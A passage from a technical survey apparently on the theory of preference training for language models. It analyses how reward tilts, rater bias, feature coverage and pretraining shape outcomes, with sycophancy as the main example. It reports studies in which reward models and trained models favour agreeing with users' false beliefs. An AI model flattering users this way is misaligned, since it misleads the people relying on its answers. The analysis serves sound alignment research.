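For a behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, the result has a simpler form. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) among reference responses that show the behaviour and m₀ the average among those that don't. Training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by m₁/m₀. Shapira and colleagues write the change in the behaviour's rate as p(1−p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where p is the original rate. They conclude that a model already confident of its answer hardly changes, because p(1−p) is close to zero. This is right in percentage points, but a rare behaviour can still become several times more common. If m₁/m₀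 is 7.39, a rate of 1% becomes 7%.

### A direction that reverses as the penalty weakens

The exact formula uses a covariance with e^(r/β), the approximation uses a covariance with r, and the two can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the user holds a false belief. Every response that agrees with the user has reward 1. Most responses that correct the user have reward 0, but a few have a large reward R.

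If R = 3 and one correction in ten receives it, the average reward is 1 for agreeing and 0.3 for correcting, so weak training favours agreement. If half of the reference policy's responses agree, β = 2 raises that share to 55%. As β shrinks, e^(3/β) grows much faster than e^(1/β). At β = 0.5, the few corrections with reward 3 gain enough probability to reduce agreement to 15%. Agreement stays at 50% when β ≈ 1.07.

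The result is more worrying if the groups are swapped, so that corrections have the higher average reward. Agreement then falls to 45% at β = 2 but rises to 85% at β = 0.5. A developer who tested the model under a strong penalty and then weakened the penalty would see agreement rise after the test had shown it falling. Long tails in the reward model's errors can cause such a reversal as easily as real differences in quality.

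Measuring the covariance of g and r again on the partly trained model's responses would reveal the reversal well before agreement rises above its starting level. Shapira and colleagues prove that as 1/β increases, the average of g changes at a rate of Cov(g, r), with the covariance taken under the current policy instead of the reference policy. In the swapped case, this covariance is negative at first and reaches zero at β ≈ 2, where agreement is at its lowest. Agreement doesn't pass its original 50% until β ≈ 1.07.

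### Measuring the tilt towards agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They took questions from sets of trivia and common misconceptions. In some prompts they added a hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In others the model had already answered, and the user objected and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first and correct the user. Three public reward models then scored the responses. The models had between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, and all were trained on human comparisons.

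The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, but gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers acknowledge that an instruction to support the user may also make a response warmer and more assertive, and they didn't control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured tilt may be a preference for that style. The reason for the tilt doesn't matter for predicting the direction of change, since accuracy fell in the worked example without any reward for being wrong. But it does matter if the instruction makes the model combine agreement with warmth more often than it otherwise would, because the covariance concerns the reference policy's ordinary responses. At least one prompt is also flawed, since it asks for the model's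 favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't a false belief.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and ran best-of-N with a different model. On prompts with a positive tilt, answers became more sycophantic as N grew. On those with a negative tilt, they became less so. Best-of-N has an exact formula of its own:

change in the average of g = N · Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of reference responses that score no higher than the given one. Here there is no training that might stop short of an optimum. But the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the winning responses, so a match in direction is not very surprising. The result mainly shows that a tilt measured on one model's instructed responses carries over to another model's ordinary ones.

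The only evidence from training itself is a single pair of checkpoints, in which a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the supervised model it started from. The tilt was positive on fewer than half of the prompts, so counting the prompts with a positive tilt would not have predicted this increase. The size of the gaps and the particular reward used to train that checkpoint must also matter.

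### Tracing the tilt to the raters

A comparison between two agreeing responses can't show whether agreeing is better than correcting. Only a pair with one of each can, and Shapira and colleagues call this a mixed pair. They summarise the raters' choices on a prompt in one number:

B = the average, over mixed pairs, of ln( P(agreeing response wins) / P(correcting response wins) ).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds that one response beats another equal its reward minus the other's. If that model describes the raters correctly and the reward model has learned from unlimited data, B equals the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. The weak-training formula becomes p(1−p)·B/β, so training increases agreement when B is positive. If raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every kind of mixed pair, B is 0.41. With β = 2, the formula then gives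 an increase of about 4 percentage points for a model that agrees 30% of the time. The exact increase is 4.4 points.

B averages log odds, so it can be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. If nine in ten agreeing responses beat any correction 60% of the time and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, agreeing responses win 54% of mixed pairs. But B is −0.09, because the tenth response's log odds are −4.6. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing responses can win almost every comparison and still have a lower average reward than corrections.

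This counterexample matters less in actual training than it appears to. The weight e^(r/β) can't go below zero, so a terrible response can lose only the probability it had. In the example, agreement falls only if β is above about 10. At β = 1, a model that agreed half the time before training would agree 57% of the time afterwards. When training is strong enough to have a noticeable effect, the share of comparisons won may predict the direction of change better here than the sign of B does.

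The other complication is that raters' choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. The paper gives an example with two agreeing responses, a and b, and two corrections, c and d. Raters usually choose b over d, d over c, and c over b, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. B is +0.32, yet the best-fitting reward is 0.07 lower on average for agreeing responses than for corrections. The reward gap is still guaranteed to be positive if B exceeds ε/(δ(1−δ)). Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the raters' choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and all those probabilities lie between δ and 1−δ. For an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the guarantee requires B to be above 0.22, which corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing response about 56% of the time.

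Several studies have looked for this preference in real data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 23 features of each pair of responses to predict raters' choices in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Other things being equal, raters favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently among the most predictive features. They also favoured truthful responses.

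Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user. The share of pairs in which the chosen response agreed more than the rejected one exceeded the share in which it agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (where members of the public vote on models' answers), and only 1.5 in Community Alignment (which collects choices from annotators in five countries). Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets.

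Agreement is often appropriate, so the overall figures are a poor measure of sycophancy. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, which a response should challenge, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The sign of the preference thus depends on who the raters are and what the developers ask of them. These are raw differences, so they don't account for other ways in which the more agreeable response may have been better. The 2023 study used regression to try to separate these effects.

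Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because supportive answers feel kinder or because the raters share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest where the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, and using separate raters should reduce it. They do not test this conjecture.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If the raters' bias is hard to remove, a developer can change the reward. Shapira and colleagues require that, when the user holds a false belief, the trained policy agree with the user no more often than the reference policy does. Among policies that meet this condition, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary optimum.

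The solution is to subtract a constant λ from the reward of every agreeing response. This divides m₁ by e^(λ/β), so the odds of agreement stay where they were if

λ = β · ln(m₁/m₀).

If m₁ is already smaller than m₀, λ is zero and no adjustment is needed. The relative probabilities of any two agreeing responses, or of any two corrections, are the same as in the ordinary optimum.

In the accuracy-and-polish example, the corresponding penalty on inaccurate answers is 0.31, equal to the missing reward for accuracy. With this penalty, accuracy stays at 60% and polish rises to 85% instead of 88%. The divergence from the reference policy is slightly lower, at 0.32 nats instead of 0.33.

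The exact λ differs for each prompt, so it takes a lot of computation and is hard to extend to new prompts. The paper therefore also derives a single λ for all prompts, which keeps average agreement from rising but allows it to rise on some prompts.

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Papadatos and Freedman had already used a similar penalty successfully. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations, to recognise sycophantic responses, and subtracted a multiple of its score from the reward. They then asked a model for feedback on 300 poems, with the user saying that they liked or disliked each one, and measured how much the user's opinion affected how positive the feedback was. As N grew towards 32, best-of-N strengthened this effect with the original reward but weakened it with the penalty.

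Best-of-32 optimises only weakly against a probe, since it chooses among responses the model would already have given. Thousands of training updates could teach the model to agree with the user in ways the probe misses. Agreement can be implicit in what a response leaves out or how it frames an issue. Papadatos and Freedman note that probes can be brittle, and Shapira and colleagues warn that optimising against any imperfect detector of agreement risks exploiting its errors.

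Shapira and colleagues' correction also applies only where the user's belief is false, so a developer has to know which beliefs are false. A developer who could reliably identify them could reward accuracy directly. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the correction. They think lowering sycophancy is fairly easy given a good detector, and leave open whether the smallest correction preserves more of the benefits of preference training than cruder penalties. Even if the correction works perfectly, it only keeps agreement at the reference policy's level, which may already be high.

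### How closely real training follows the formula

The covariance formula describes a policy that is optimal on each prompt separately. Real runs may stop early or converge to a different policy. For example, in GX-Chen and colleagues' test with the outputs 1 and 2, the covariance between reward and either output was zero, yet most runs collapsed onto one of them.

Some algorithms also change the objective during training. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, across the responses to a prompt. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) interprets this as replacing the penalty coefficient β with β·σ, where σ is computed under the current policy. For the polish reward, σ is 0.50 at the start and 0.32 when 88% of responses are polished, so the effective coefficient falls by about a third. The coefficient also differs between prompts. Prompts on which the reward hardly varies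 get a weaker penalty and have more influence on the overall result, so a behaviour that should fall on average under a single β could rise instead.

The exact solution also assumes unlimited capacity, so a reward for polish on travel questions has no effect on medical answers. A neural network uses the same parameters for both, so the reward may well change its medical answers too. Reward models generalise in the same way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a reward model to associate agreement with reward more broadly. The model would then reward agreement with false claims too.

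The reward model also learns from a finite number of comparisons. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) compares finding the best response to each prompt with recovering the whole tilted policy. If the best response is always ahead of the others by a clear margin, the expected loss from picking the wrong one shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, n. The existing bound for the whole policy shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. The covariance depends on the rewards of all the responses, so a reward model may rank the best answer first while its errors on the others still affect how behaviours change.

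To isolate the reward's effect in training, Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed only the instructions to an automated judge and kept the starting model, prompts and algorithm the same. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using two rubrics for each of 20 values, one rewarding the value and the other its opposite. The rubric rewarding social harmony, for example, favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps, for all 20 values, the model endorsed claims that needed correction more often when trained with the rubric rewarding the value than with the opposite rubric. The average rates were 39.9% with the rubrics rewarding the values, 36.9% with the opposite rubrics and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The gap between the two sets of rubrics had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 points.

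Three points is a modest effect for such blunt instructions, and the 20 values had been picked because they were expected to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions, as one would expect if the direction depends on how each rubric happens to correlate with agreement.

However, sycophancy does not always come from preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested successive checkpoints of three openly documented models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, on three sycophancy benchmarks. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In all nine, the score before preference training was already at least 92% of the score afterwards. Yet for all three models, the chosen responses in the preference data scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal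 measure of sycophancy.

The covariance formula suggests two possible reasons for this. The change depends on the reference policy's own responses, where a correlation found in the training pairs may be weaker or absent. Agreement may also have had little room to rise. SmolLM3 sided with the user's stated opinion 91.8% of the time before preference training, which makes p(1−p) less than a third of its maximum. For OLMo 3, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in a later stage that used verifiable rewards instead of preferences. A reward for correct answers can raise agreement if correctness and agreement are correlated in the model's responses, but Yang and colleagues did not measure that correlation.

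## Which differences between responses the comparisons can test

In the accuracy-and-polish example, the reward model gave accuracy no weight because raters could not express a preference about it through the comparisons. This can happen even when raters care a great deal about accuracy and notice every error. If the two responses in each pair are equally accurate, raters have to choose on other grounds, and they would make the same choices however much they valued accuracy.

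### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, distinguish two properties of a preference dataset. A *measurable preference* is a feature that varies between the responses in a pair, so the labels could reveal a preference for or against it. An *expressed preference* is a feature that predicts which response raters chose. The prompts and the way developers generated the responses determine which preferences are measurable, so developers can examine this before they pay for labels. Expressed preferences also depend on the raters.

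The plain and friendly answers about the Eiffel Tower differ in friendliness and length but not in accuracy. Changing the date in the friendly answer from 1889 to 1887 makes them differ in accuracy too, but a rater who picks the plain answer may have wanted the right date or just a short reply. A choice between "1889." and "1887." tests accuracy alone.

Raters may also be indifferent to a feature that does vary. In Community Alignment, the dataset with annotators in five countries, some responses made the answer depend on the user's own circumstances instead of giving a definite recommendation. This changed a response's chance of winning by only one percentage point, so the annotators showed almost no preference about it. The labels also show no preference about a feature that never varies, but that isn't evidence of indifference, because the raters had no chance to express a preference.

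### What choices reveal about a linear reward

To make this exact, suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features,

r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y),

where φ(x, y) lists the features of response y, such as polish and accuracy, and w holds a weight for each. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to teach robots how people want a task done. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, apply it to language models. In their version, φ is the network without its last layer, and w is the layer that turns its output into a score.

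For a pair with feature difference δ = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b), the Bradley-Terry model becomes

P(a beats b) = σ(w·δ).

Let M be the average of δδᵀ over all n pairs. It is arbitrary which response we call a, so we can treat the differences as averaging zero, which makes M their covariance matrix. For any direction v in the space of features,

vᵀMv = the average of (v·δ)² over the pairs,

which measures how much the pairs differ along v. If it is zero, then v·δ = 0 for every pair, and the weights w and w + cv predict exactly the same choices for any number c. Collecting more labels on pairs like these can't tell the two apart.

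The training procedure then determines the weight along v, and the raters have no influence on it. Each step of gradient descent changes w by a combination of the δ's, none of which has a component along v, so the weight along v keeps its initial value. If the loss also includes a penalty on large weights, the weight along v shrinks to zero.

Most features vary at least a little between responses, but the labels determine some weights more precisely than others. A pair whose features differ by δ adds P(1−P)·δδᵀ to the Fisher information about the weights w, where P is the modelled probability that the first response is preferred. When the weights are near zero, P is about ½ and the pair adds about ¼δδᵀ. If m such pairs differ only in one feature, by one unit, the standard error of that feature's weight is about 2/√m.

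Take 10,000 pairs, each differing in at most one feature. Half of them differ in polish and 1% in accuracy:

| Feature | Pairs that differ in it | Standard error of its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 5,000 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy | 100 | 0.2 |
| A feature that never varies | 0 | no limit |

In the previous section, a weight of 0.31 on accuracy was enough to stop accuracy from falling. If that is the true weight, raters will choose the accurate answer in about 58 of the 100 pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the weight will run from roughly −0.1 to 0.7. There is about a 5% chance that raters will choose the accurate answer in fewer than half of the pairs, in which case the reward model will learn to favour errors. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 would take 1,600 pairs that differ in accuracy, or 160,000 pairs in all if developers kept sampling in the same way.

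Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it predicts raters' choices on pairs held out of training. This check would miss the problem. In this example, a model that gave no weight to accuracy would do worse on only 1% of those pairs, where it would be right 50% of the time instead of 58%. Its overall score would drop by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Features that vary together

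The responses in a real pair usually differ in several ways. Suppose the responses in each of 5,000 pairs differ in both polish and accuracy, and the polished response is the accurate one in 95% of pairs. The standard error of each weight rises from 0.03 to 0.065, because only the other 5% of pairs separate the effect of polish from that of accuracy.

If polished answers are always the accurate ones, the labels determine only the sum of the reward model's weights on polish and accuracy. Gradient descent from zero then splits that sum equally between them. If raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, the reward model would give each feature a weight of 0.5. It would predict the raters' choices on the training pairs as well as their true weights would, but it would give a polished, false answer the same score as an unpolished, accurate one.

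*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found this kind of error on three tasks. The reward models easily picked up features that had no causal role in the preferences, and removing those features from the input eliminated some of the failures. According to the paper, a learned reward can seem very close to the true one and still fail badly once a policy optimises it.

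People use background knowledge to resolve such cases. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. We assume the student chose Brown partly for its small classes, not because it comes earlier in the alphabet. The standard Bradley-Terry model includes no such assumption, so it treats every difference in its features as an equally plausible reason.

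Developers could try to collect pairs that differ in one fact and little else, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, points out that very similar pairs can make labels noisy and expensive. If the rejected answers are all obviously bad, however, a model may learn about format or refusals without learning anything about subtle truthfulness.

### A bound that depends on feature coverage

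Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove how far the estimated weights ŵ can be from the true weights w*. With probability at least 1 − ε,

‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ K · √( (d + log(1/ε)) / (γ²n) + λB² ), with the norm taken in M + λI.

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of pairs, K is a constant, and B is an assumed upper limit on the length of w. The small positive number λ keeps the matrix invertible. The factor γ is the least information a pair can carry, which is the value of P(1−P) when the choice is as lopsided as the assumptions allow. It falls from ¼ towards zero as the permitted reward gaps grow.

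The choice of norm matters most. For an error vector e = ŵ − w*, and leaving λ aside,

‖e‖² = eᵀMe = the average of (e·δ)² over the pairs.

Each e·δ is the error in the predicted reward gap for one pair, so the norm is the typical error in predicted gaps across the dataset. As n grows, the bound guarantees good predictions on pairs like those the raters saw, but it does not guarantee that the weights are right. In a direction where the paired responses never differed, M contributes nothing, and the bound still permits an error of the order of B, which already follows from the assumption that the weights have length at most B.

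A trained policy may depend heavily on such a direction. Let u be the change in average features from the reference policy to the trained one. The reward model's error about the benefit of that change is e·u, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

|e·u| ≤ ‖e‖ · √( uᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹u ).

The square root measures *feature coverage* and is larger for changes that the data cover poorly. In the example with 10,000 pairs, M has an entry of 0.5 for polish and 0.01 for accuracy. If λ is negligible, the square root is 1.4 for a one-unit change in polish and 10 for a one-unit change in accuracy. The permitted error is therefore seven times as large for accuracy as for polish, which is also the ratio of their standard errors.

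Zhu and colleagues use this result to recommend pessimism, which means lowering each policy's estimated value by a margin proportional to the policy's coverage factor. They construct a case with four possible responses in which always picking the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of comparisons, n. With pessimism, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They also suggest that their analysis justifies penalties for moving away from the original model, since these keep the policy near the data.

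The KL penalty is only a rough substitute, however, because M doesn't appear in it. In the example, the comparisons tested polish 50 times as often as accuracy. A pessimistic margin would therefore be seven times as large for accuracy, but the KL penalty doesn't adjust for how often each was tested.

The formula also shows that the most useful pairs to label next are those whose feature difference δ has the worst coverage. *Asking Smarter Questions* likewise proposes aiming preference queries at features that a robot's training has left underspecified. Both approaches work only if the features are known in advance. Zhu and colleagues also assume that φ stays fixed, but developers usually train the whole network, which can change the features.

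### Finding the features in real datasets

Movva and colleagues extract a list of features from the text of real comparisons, which do not come with one. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active components, to describe each difference with about four of 32 learned features.

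To find out what a feature means, the researchers show a language model five response pairs on which the feature has a high value and ask what distinguishes the responses. Another model applies that description to 300 further pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if this model's values correlate significantly with the feature's own. On average about 20 of the 32 features pass, compared with 5 of 32 when they replace the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way to summarise variation. These steps use no labels, so they describe measurable preferences. In the last step, the researchers estimate how well each feature predicts raters' choices, controlling for the difference in length.

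They applied this to seven datasets: HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF, the preference mixture for Tülu 3, votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), and pairs of Reddit comments with different numbers of upvotes. They tested the features by comparing the features' predictions with those of a 3-billion-parameter reward model, using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Averaged over five of the datasets, the features scored 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

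Annotators' explanations offer a separate check. Some Community Alignment annotators explained in writing why they chose a response. In a sample of 5,000 explanations, 60% mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

The study can't measure how well these datasets test factual accuracy. Movva and colleagues kept ambiguous cases but removed queries with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. They reasoned that correctness might dominate the choices on those queries and that text embeddings probably don't encode it. The embedding problem would limit the method even without the filter, since changing "1889" to "1887" in a response should barely change its embedding. So the absence of an "accurate" feature from their lists doesn't show that the responses were equally accurate. Movva and colleagues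 also suggest that correctness on particular prompts may account for part of the reward model's lead over their features.

### How sampling changes what a dataset can measure

PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed their annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM collected responses independently from 21 language models. Community Alignment prompted a single model to generate several responses at once that represented diverse values.

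The preferences that could be measured differed between PRISM and Community Alignment. PRISM responses varied mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. On abortion or religion, for example, one response might give substantive information while the other declined to answer. Community Alignment responses had a fairly uniform style but differed in content, such as whether they raised environmental issues or gave practical steps instead of advice about mindset.

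This comparison can't isolate the effect of sampling, because the two datasets also had different annotators and prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), which introduced Community Alignment, reports a controlled test. It used the PRISM prompts with three sets of candidate responses: independent samples from one Llama model, the original responses from 21 models, and responses that the same Llama model generated together when instructed to represent diverse values. An automated judge labelled all three sets according to one value at a time, for example by preferring the more traditional response.

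The judge preferred models fine-tuned on either set of independent samples to their original versions only about half the time, as expected by chance. It preferred models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied responses about 70 to 90% of the time. Since the same judge labelled the data and scored the results, the difference can be explained by the candidate responses rather than the judge's preferences. Independent samples seldom differed in the values they expressed. On a separate group of everyday prompts, only 15% of sets of four independent samples included a response with traditional values, compared with 60% of the varied sets.

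Drawing responses from 21 models instead of one made little difference to the range of values expressed, so a developer can't assume that responses from many sources vary in the features that matter. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, didn't reliably broaden that range either.

### What raters expressed, and what relabelling changed

In the Arena votes, Movva and colleagues found that Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Refusing the user's request lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the refusals were mostly appropriate and the winning response often contained unsafe material. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points.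 Developers often mix such datasets, and a reward model with a single weight for refusing would have to fit a compromise between the two preferences.

An expressed preference is also an average over raters, who may disagree. Overall, Community Alignment annotators strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

Movva and colleagues then tried correcting the Arena labels by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs with the strongest values of the refusal feature. A reward model trained on the original labels picked the safe response on 8.9% of the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where guessing would give 25%. A model trained with 1,000 pairs relabelled picked the safe response on 46.2%, and its scores on the other parts of the benchmark weren't significantly different.

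The two Arena releases in the study hold about 240,000 votes before filtering, so this is a large effect for 1,000 labels. It is less surprising under the linear model, where the information in a pair grows with the square of its feature difference, so the pairs with the largest differences have a disproportionate influence on the weight. Even so, the corrected reward model failed on more than half of the safety questions, and the researchers did not train a policy with it.

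Relabelling worked here because Arena already contained pairs in which one response refused and the other complied. Relabelling changes which response in a pair is preferred, but not which differences the pairs can test. If no pair contains both an accurate and an inaccurate answer, a developer can't express a preference for accuracy by swapping labels.

### What fills in an untested feature

In the linear model, an untested direction keeps its initial weight. But features as people name them needn't be separate directions inside a network, so a pretrained reward model might still get an untested feature right. After training from initial weights w₀, the predicted gap for a new pair with feature difference u is

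w₀·u + Σᵢ αᵢ (δᵢ·u),

where the sum runs over the training pairs and the α's depend on the labels. Comparisons that vary only in polish therefore affect the reward for accuracy if the network represents the two differences in partly overlapping directions. Suppose that training produces a weight of 1 along the polish direction, starting from zero, and that the accuracy difference has length 1. If the cosine between the two is 0.2, the accurate answer gains 0.2, as if raters chose it 55% of the time. If the cosine is −0.2, it loses 0.2. Pretraining largely determines that overlap, and the comparisons alone cannot show which way it goes.

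Wojtowicz and colleagues provide some evidence for optimism, finding that language models give sensible reasons when asked to explain people's choices. From these reasons they derived 10 to 15 named directions for each of several domains and restricted the preference model to those directions. In two preregistered experiments with about 450 people each, this improved predictions of new choices about moral dilemmas and films. So pretrained models do encode a good deal about what people care about. But this method had to put that information into the preference model explicitly, which ordinary reward-model training does not do. The experiments also didn't include chatbot responses, where the named directions captured only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14 to 17% in the other domains.

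If pretraining reliably filled the gaps left by the comparisons correctly, reward models from different pretraining runs should agree. To test this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of T5, a family of language models, that differed only in their random seed. They then trained five reward models from each copy on the same comparisons. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out pairs. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time.

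Some of those picks may have been near-ties, but reward models from other runs also gave the winning responses clearly lower scores than reward models from the same run did, and the gap persisted in larger models. The reward models disagreed even more as a policy was trained against one of them. The comparisons evidently left part of the reward undetermined, and a different random seed was enough to change what the models learned for that part.

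The differences between model families are more systematic. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about achievement and autonomy, such as "freedom". The underlying Gemma and Llama language models showed the same split in their word probabilities, even before instruction tuning.

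To rule out differences in data, the researchers trained reward models from both families on identical comparisons with identical settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the families narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. With a separate dataset, removing most of the gap seemed to require about 100,000 pairs or more. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

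This roughly matches the linear model's prediction that when the comparisons test a feature only weakly, its initial value persists but fades as relevant evidence accumulates. However, one-word answers are unlike most of what raters compare, and neither "love" nor "freedom" is the correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining supplies the behaviour that the comparisons leave open, but not whether that behaviour is good.

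None of these experiments tested whether a reward model scores accurate responses higher after training only on pairs whose two responses were equally accurate. A developer who relies on pretraining to put the right weight on accuracy would need to run that test on their own base model, since a result for one model family may not hold for another.

### Whether repeated rounds narrow the comparisons

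On-policy training can collect new comparisons as the model changes, but each round changes which differences the next round can measure. If a feature appears in a share p of responses, two independent samples differ in it with probability 2p(1−p). In the accuracy-and-polish example, training raised the share of polished responses from 50% to 88%, so the share of pairs that differ in polish fell from 50% to 21%. Another tilt of the same strength would raise the share of polished responses to 98% and reduce the share of differing pairs to 3.5%.

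That does little harm if the weight on polish was right, but if it was wrong, later rounds have fewer pairs that can correct it. Later rounds may test other features better. In the version of the example where plain answers are more often accurate, the share of pairs that differ in accuracy but not in polish rises from 20% to 38% after the first round, because most pairs now contain two polished answers. Raters who can recognise errors would then have more chances to penalise them.

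There is some evidence of narrowing in practice. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) examined a method in which a model repeatedly writes responses, judges them and trains on the results with DPO. The chosen and rejected responses grew more alike, which weakened the training signal. The paper's remedy takes the rejected responses from the initial model and uses a more advanced version to help obtain the chosen ones. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the win rate on an automated chat benchmark from 19.7% to 29.4%. But pairing old responses with new ones mainly restores differences that training has already produced, so it probably adds few tests of neglected features.

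Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, tracked the features of responses over four rounds, using GPT-4o to identify the most prominent ones in each response, such as its format or tone. With two standard methods, the mix of features moved steadily away from the initial model's. The models' implicit rewards also became worse at ranking honest and harmless responses above their alternatives. The researchers' own method, which uses varied system prompts to keep the original mix of features, improved both rankings.

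These figures measure how common each feature was, not how often the two responses in a pair differed in it. The study's results on differences within pairs are mixed. Using different system prompts for the two responses, to make them vary more, raised the win rate on the same chat benchmark from 10.8% to 12.3%. Gradually making those prompts more alike over the rounds raised it further, to 15.2%, so smaller differences in later rounds were not harmful in themselves.

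In both studies, models labelled the new pairs. A fixed judge can only apply the preferences it already has, including any it inherited from pretraining, so neither study shows what would happen if people compared the new responses.

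## Which responses the data cover, and where DPO escapes the penalty

Even comparisons that test accuracy thoroughly do so only on the responses that raters saw. Training changes which responses a model gives, so the trained policy may depend on reward estimates for text that hardly appears in the data. *Response coverage* is how well the distribution that produced the compared responses represents the responses the trained policy will give. Good coverage limits how badly a reward model that is accurate on its own data can mislead a policy. DPO and on-policy training start from the same penalised objective but need different amounts of coverage.

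### Three coverage conditions

If the compared responses were sampled from the reference policy, the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is how many times as likely a response is under the trained policy as in the data. Each condition below requires this ratio to be at most C for every prompt and response, but for a different set of policies. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the first two conditions to compare DPO with on-policy training.

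| Condition | Policies that must satisfy the limit | Smallest C for the Eiffel Tower answers |
|---|---|---|
| Global coverage | Every possible policy | 4 |
| Local coverage | Every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference | 2, for 0.144 nats |
| Single-policy coverage | One policy, usually the optimum | 3, for the optimum at β = 0.5 |

The reference policy gives the friendly answer 25% of the time, so a policy that always gives it has a probability ratio of 4 to the reference on that answer. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.144 nats from the reference can give the friendly answer 50% of the time, and the optimal policy at β = 0.5 gives it 75% of the time.

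No language model has useful global coverage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Their probabilities sum to at most one, so the least likely response has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, and C must be at least 10⁴⁷⁰. Single-policy coverage is much easier to achieve, because the reward tilt multiplies any probability by at most e^(R/β), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest reward. This bound is still about 22,000 when R = 1 and β = 0.1.

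In practice, the compared responses often come from models other than the reference policy. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) therefore defines coverage by the policy that collected the data, whereas several earlier analyses assume that this is also the reference policy. If the two differ, the KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy, not from the one that collected the data. If the reference policy gives a response 1% of the time, keeping it at 1% adds nothing to the penalty, even if the models that supplied the comparisons never produced it.

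### Why a small KL divergence doesn't ensure coverage

The largest ratio is a harsh standard, because one freakish response can determine it. A milder measure averages the ratio over the trained policy's own responses:

C^π = E_π[π/π_ref] = Σ π²/π_ref.

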